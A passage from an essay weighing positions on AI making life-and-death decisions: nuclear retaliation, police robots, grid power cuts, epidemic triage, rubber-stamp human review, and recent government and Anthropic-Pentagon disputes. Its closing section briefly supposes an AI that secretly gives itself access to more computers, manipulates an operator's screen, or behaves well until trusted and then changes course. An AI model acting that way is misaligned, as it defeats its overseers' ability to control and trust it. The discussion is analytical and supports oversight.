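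| Police use of lethal force | Allow if robots wrongly kill fewer people | Strong objection, weaker if there is no time to ask anyone | Strong objection, as with a soldier | No objection if every group is safer |
| Cutting power to some districts | Allow if fewer people die | Weak objection if officials chose the order, stronger if the AI did | No objection | No objection if districts share the risk |
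| Setting priorities in an epidemic | Allow if the AI serves the chosen goal better | Strong objection, because people have time to decide | No objection | Objection if some people can foresee that they will lose |

The positions come closest to agreeing about nuclear weapons. Even people who think reliability should settle the matter would need evidence that the AI would not launch by mistake. To be 95% sure that the chance of a false launch is below 1 in 1,000 a year, a government would have to run the system for about 3,000 years without one. Simulations are a poor substitute. The Singaporean research institute RSIS points out in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* that there is little data for training or testing such systems, and that one that does well in simulations may still struggle in real operations. Someone who accepts driverless cars because of their record over millions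 of miles can therefore reject the nuclear AI by the same standard.

People who object mainly to intentional killing have a more basic complaint about automatic retaliation. A missile aimed at a city's population kills civilians intentionally, which is wrong whether a president or a computer launches it. The argument from benefit is also weaker here. Suppose automatic retaliation deterred attacks so well that everyone was safer, including the enemy's citizens. Judged by expected risk alone, it would be justified, and so would Harris's organ lottery. People can reject both because both involve deliberately killing people who are not liable to be killed.

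### Police robots

If intentional killing is what matters, the man with the hostage is in much the same position as an enemy soldier. The robot shoots him to stop him, so a person should first judge that the police may shoot this particular man. If he is about to fire and there is no time to ask anyone, saving the hostage may outweigh the objection.

If what matters is whether a person benefits from the machines, an armed man facing a police robot differs from a soldier facing the enemy's weapons. The soldier gains nothing from those weapons, but the man lives in the area the police serve. If robots shoot fewer people by mistake than officers do, they made him safer until he picked up the gun. They might well shoot fewer, because officers sometimes fire out of fear for their own lives, whereas the police can accept losing a robot.

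Suppose, using invented figures, that officers wrongly shoot 50 people a year, including 5 deaf people who did not hear an order, while robots would wrongly shoot 20, including 15 deaf people. Someone who looks only at overall reliability would accept the robots because the total is lower. Someone who appeals to benefit would object because the robots would wrongly shoot three times as many deaf people as officers do. That objection would disappear if the robots were safer for everyone, but the objection to intentional killing without a human judgement would remain. People who hold this second objection could still let a robot enter a building and talk to a suspect, as long as an officer had to approve any shot.

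### Power cuts

Grid operators already use automatic switches that disconnect districts when supply falls too far below demand, because a collapse can spread within seconds. Any deaths that result are side effects, since the power cut would save the grid just as well if everyone with a ventilator at home had a charged battery.

A hypothetical power grid serves ten equal districts and collapses once every ten years, killing ten people in each. An AI prevents these collapses by cutting off one district for a few hours every year, and two people die there each time. Over ten years, deaths fall from 100 to 20. If the districts take turns, each loses 2 people instead of 10. But if the AI always cuts off the same district, perhaps because it has the fewest factories, all 20 deaths happen there, twice as many as that district lost before.

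The same number of people die in both versions, and nobody intends their deaths. Residents of the unlucky district can complain that they bear a risk that benefits only others. Defenders of the parity argument, and people who object only to intentional killing, would need a separate principle of fairness to explain what is wrong.

As with the liver score, people who think no machine should decide who lives or dies would object less to an AI that followed a rota written by officials than to one that concluded on its own that one district mattered least.

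### Priorities in an epidemic

Officials planning a vaccination programme usually have days or weeks, so they cannot justify letting a machine decide by saying there was no time to ask a person. The objection to machines deciding who lives or dies is therefore much harder to outweigh here than it is for the grid. People who object only to intentional killing do not share this objection, because nobody intends the patients at the back of the queue to die.

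The epidemic also shows a limit to judging AI by its reliability. Suppose one plan saves 100 people who would each live another 5 years, and another saves 60 people who would each live another 40. The first saves more people, but the second saves more years of life, 2,400 compared with 500. No test of accuracy can show which plan is better. Once people have chosen a goal, evidence can show how well the AI serves it. Defenders of the parity argument can reply that committees face the same problem, but they would then be accepting that evidence of reliability does not settle every case.

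### How much each position rules out

Taken literally, the rule that no machine should decide who lives or dies covers much of government and medicine. Officials affect who dies when they set speed limits or divide the budget for flood defences, and so do hospitals when they schedule operations. AI could still collect information, but people would have to make the decisions, even where a machine would do better. If the rule is only a reason that other considerations can outweigh, people could keep control of decisions that leave moral questions open and allow time for thought, and let software handle most of the rest.

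If the special objection is only to intentional killing, it does not bar AI from running the power grid, dispatching ambulances or planning vaccinations. A government would still have to show that the AI performed well, that some official was accountable for its decisions, and that the people at risk had agreed or stood to gain. Those requirements could rule out a particular system for years, but a better system or a better law could meet them.

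Defenders of the parity argument would have regulators compare the mistakes people and AI make in each use, and let AI take over wherever it did better. Those who appeal to consent and benefit would also want separate figures for each group that might be worse off.

### One system in many jobs

Approving uses one at a time is easier when each use has its own machine. A Phalanx gun cannot rank patients for liver transplants, but a general AI model may help with both targeting and medicine. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the American military's uses of Claude, a family of AI models developed by Anthropic, the company he runs.

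The same AI model could help a commander choose whom to shoot and a hospital choose whom to treat. If the objection is to intentional killing, it makes little sense to ban or approve the model as a whole. The rules have to apply to uses, and somebody has to check what each customer does with the model. A shared model does strengthen one part of the parity argument. People who object to the weapon because nobody can fully explain how its software works also have to object to the hospital's use of that software.

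Testing each use separately can also miss the danger of several systems failing together. Suppose separate systems run a country's grid, hospitals, police robots and vaccination programme, and each has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. If the faults are independent, the chance that all four fail in the same year is 1 in 100 million. If one model with the same fault rate runs everything and any fault affects all its uses, the chance is 1 in 100. The expected number of failures is the same, but a blackout is much more dangerous when the hospitals are failing too.

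### When advice amounts to a decision

If an official almost always follows an AI's advice and has no independent grounds for rejecting it, the AI in effect makes the decision, even though governments often promise that AI will only advise. Time pressure makes this more likely. RSIS warns that an AI's recommendations can look more objective than human assessments, so the operators of nuclear command systems may rely on them too much in a crisis. Jungherr and colleagues argue that a person who is formally in the loop must also be able to understand the system, monitor it and step in, and must be responsible for the result.

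A reviewer should usually agree with good advice, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that the AI is in effect making the decisions. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 10, agreeing with the AI 99% of the time. If all 10 were wrong, she has halved the number of errors. If she chose the 10 at random, she probably caught none of the errors and added about 10 new ones.

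A better test is what she does when the advice is wrong. Her employer could mix in some deliberately bad recommendations, as airports do when they show baggage screeners false images of weapons. It could also have her record her own judgement on some cases before she sees the AI's. Independent knowledge helps people recognise bad advice. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more.

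Someone who cares only about reliability can accept a human reviewer who never disagrees with the AI, or remove her, as long as few errors remain. Anyone who holds one of the two positions that require human judgement can accept neither arrangement. If the reviewer merely repeats the AI's recommendation, the objection to a machine deciding also applies to a machine advising.

### The US-China statement on nuclear weapons

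In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The readout gives no reason, but the sentence appears in a paragraph on the risks of AI. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it a step forward on "AI safety and risk" in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting* (2024). This suggests a worry about accidents that more reliable AI could resolve, which is closest to the view that reliability should decide. But all four positions support human control of a launch today, so we cannot tell from the agreement alone which one the leaders held.

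A year later, the UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) cited the US-China statement and gave fuller reasons. It warned that malfunctions, biased or misleading outputs, intrusion and less time to respond could each lead to accidental or unauthorised use. Apart from the loss of human control itself, these worries are also contingent.

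The resolution demands human control over entire nuclear command and communications systems, whereas Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use the weapons. Under their narrower wording, a country can keep a person in charge of the launch while AI supplies the warning on which that person acts. Britain and France have a broader policy, which also requires human involvement in actions "critical to informing" the decision. According to RSIS, 118 countries voted for the resolution and 9 against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France, while China was among the 44 that abstained. The three Western powers said the text ignored AI's possible benefits for these systems.

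AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a newer agreement that may reach beyond nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Donald Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in "any military decisions", but he also described the agreement as covering "major" operations. The first wording might restrict even a Phalanx in automatic mode, while the second probably would not. Bessent gave no moral reason for either wording.

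### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Amodei's statement shows that the objection to the weapons was about reliability. He accepted that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but said today's AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making these systems more reliable.

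Amodei calls for guardrails that "don't exist today", which implies that the weapons could be acceptable once they do. Just before this, he writes that, without proper oversight, the weapons cannot be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops. Read alone, that might suggest an objection in principle. But his reasons fit the view that evidence should settle each case, not the view that machines must never decide who lives or dies, or that intentional killing always requires a human judgement.

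Amodei calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and warns that powerful AI could combine scattered records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. More reliable AI would make that problem worse. Anthropic therefore objected to surveillance in principle, even though it kills nobody, while its objection to autonomous weapons was only contingent.

The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic said that no amount of intimidation would change its position, which doesn't rule out changing it in response to better evidence. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, as Amodei confirmed in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. In August, a judge found the blacklisting illegal, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the label, with one judge dissenting,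 as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". A system that proposes targets for a person to approve falls outside this definition, even if that person hardly ever rejects one. This gap matters in practice, since Jungherr and colleagues mention reports that American air strikes on Iran in 2026 used AI to select targets.

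### Britain's call and AI with its own aims

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, warns of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways that people might be unable to understand or control. Burnham gave these reasons rather than the principle that no machine should decide who lives or dies, although his call sounds similar to it.

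The heads of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had written to Burnham the day before. They said there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

None of the four positions matches these reasons, which are about whether people can control AI at all. One of Burnham's four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. A driverless taxi or a grid controller could meet that condition and still make life-and-death decisions.

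An AI that pursued its own aims could be dangerous even in a job where no lives are at stake. If it wrote software for a bank and secretly gave itself access to more computers, the bank would have good reason to want people in control. The MELD formula has no aims and cannot resist being replaced, but someone may still think it should not rank liver patients.

The two concerns also call for different safeguards. An officer who carefully considers every shot may satisfy those who want a human judgement about each victim, but she offers much less protection against an AI that controls what appears on her screen. For that, people need other ways to check what the AI is doing, limits on what it can reach, and a way to shut it down that it cannot block.

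If an AI might have its own aims, its record is also weaker evidence of how it will behave. A self-driving car's crash record helps predict its future crashes because the car does not drive better to win approval. A capable AI might behave well until officials trusted it and then act differently. A government could therefore let a simple automatic switch control power cuts but refuse to let a more capable AI with an equally good record do so, without being inconsistent.
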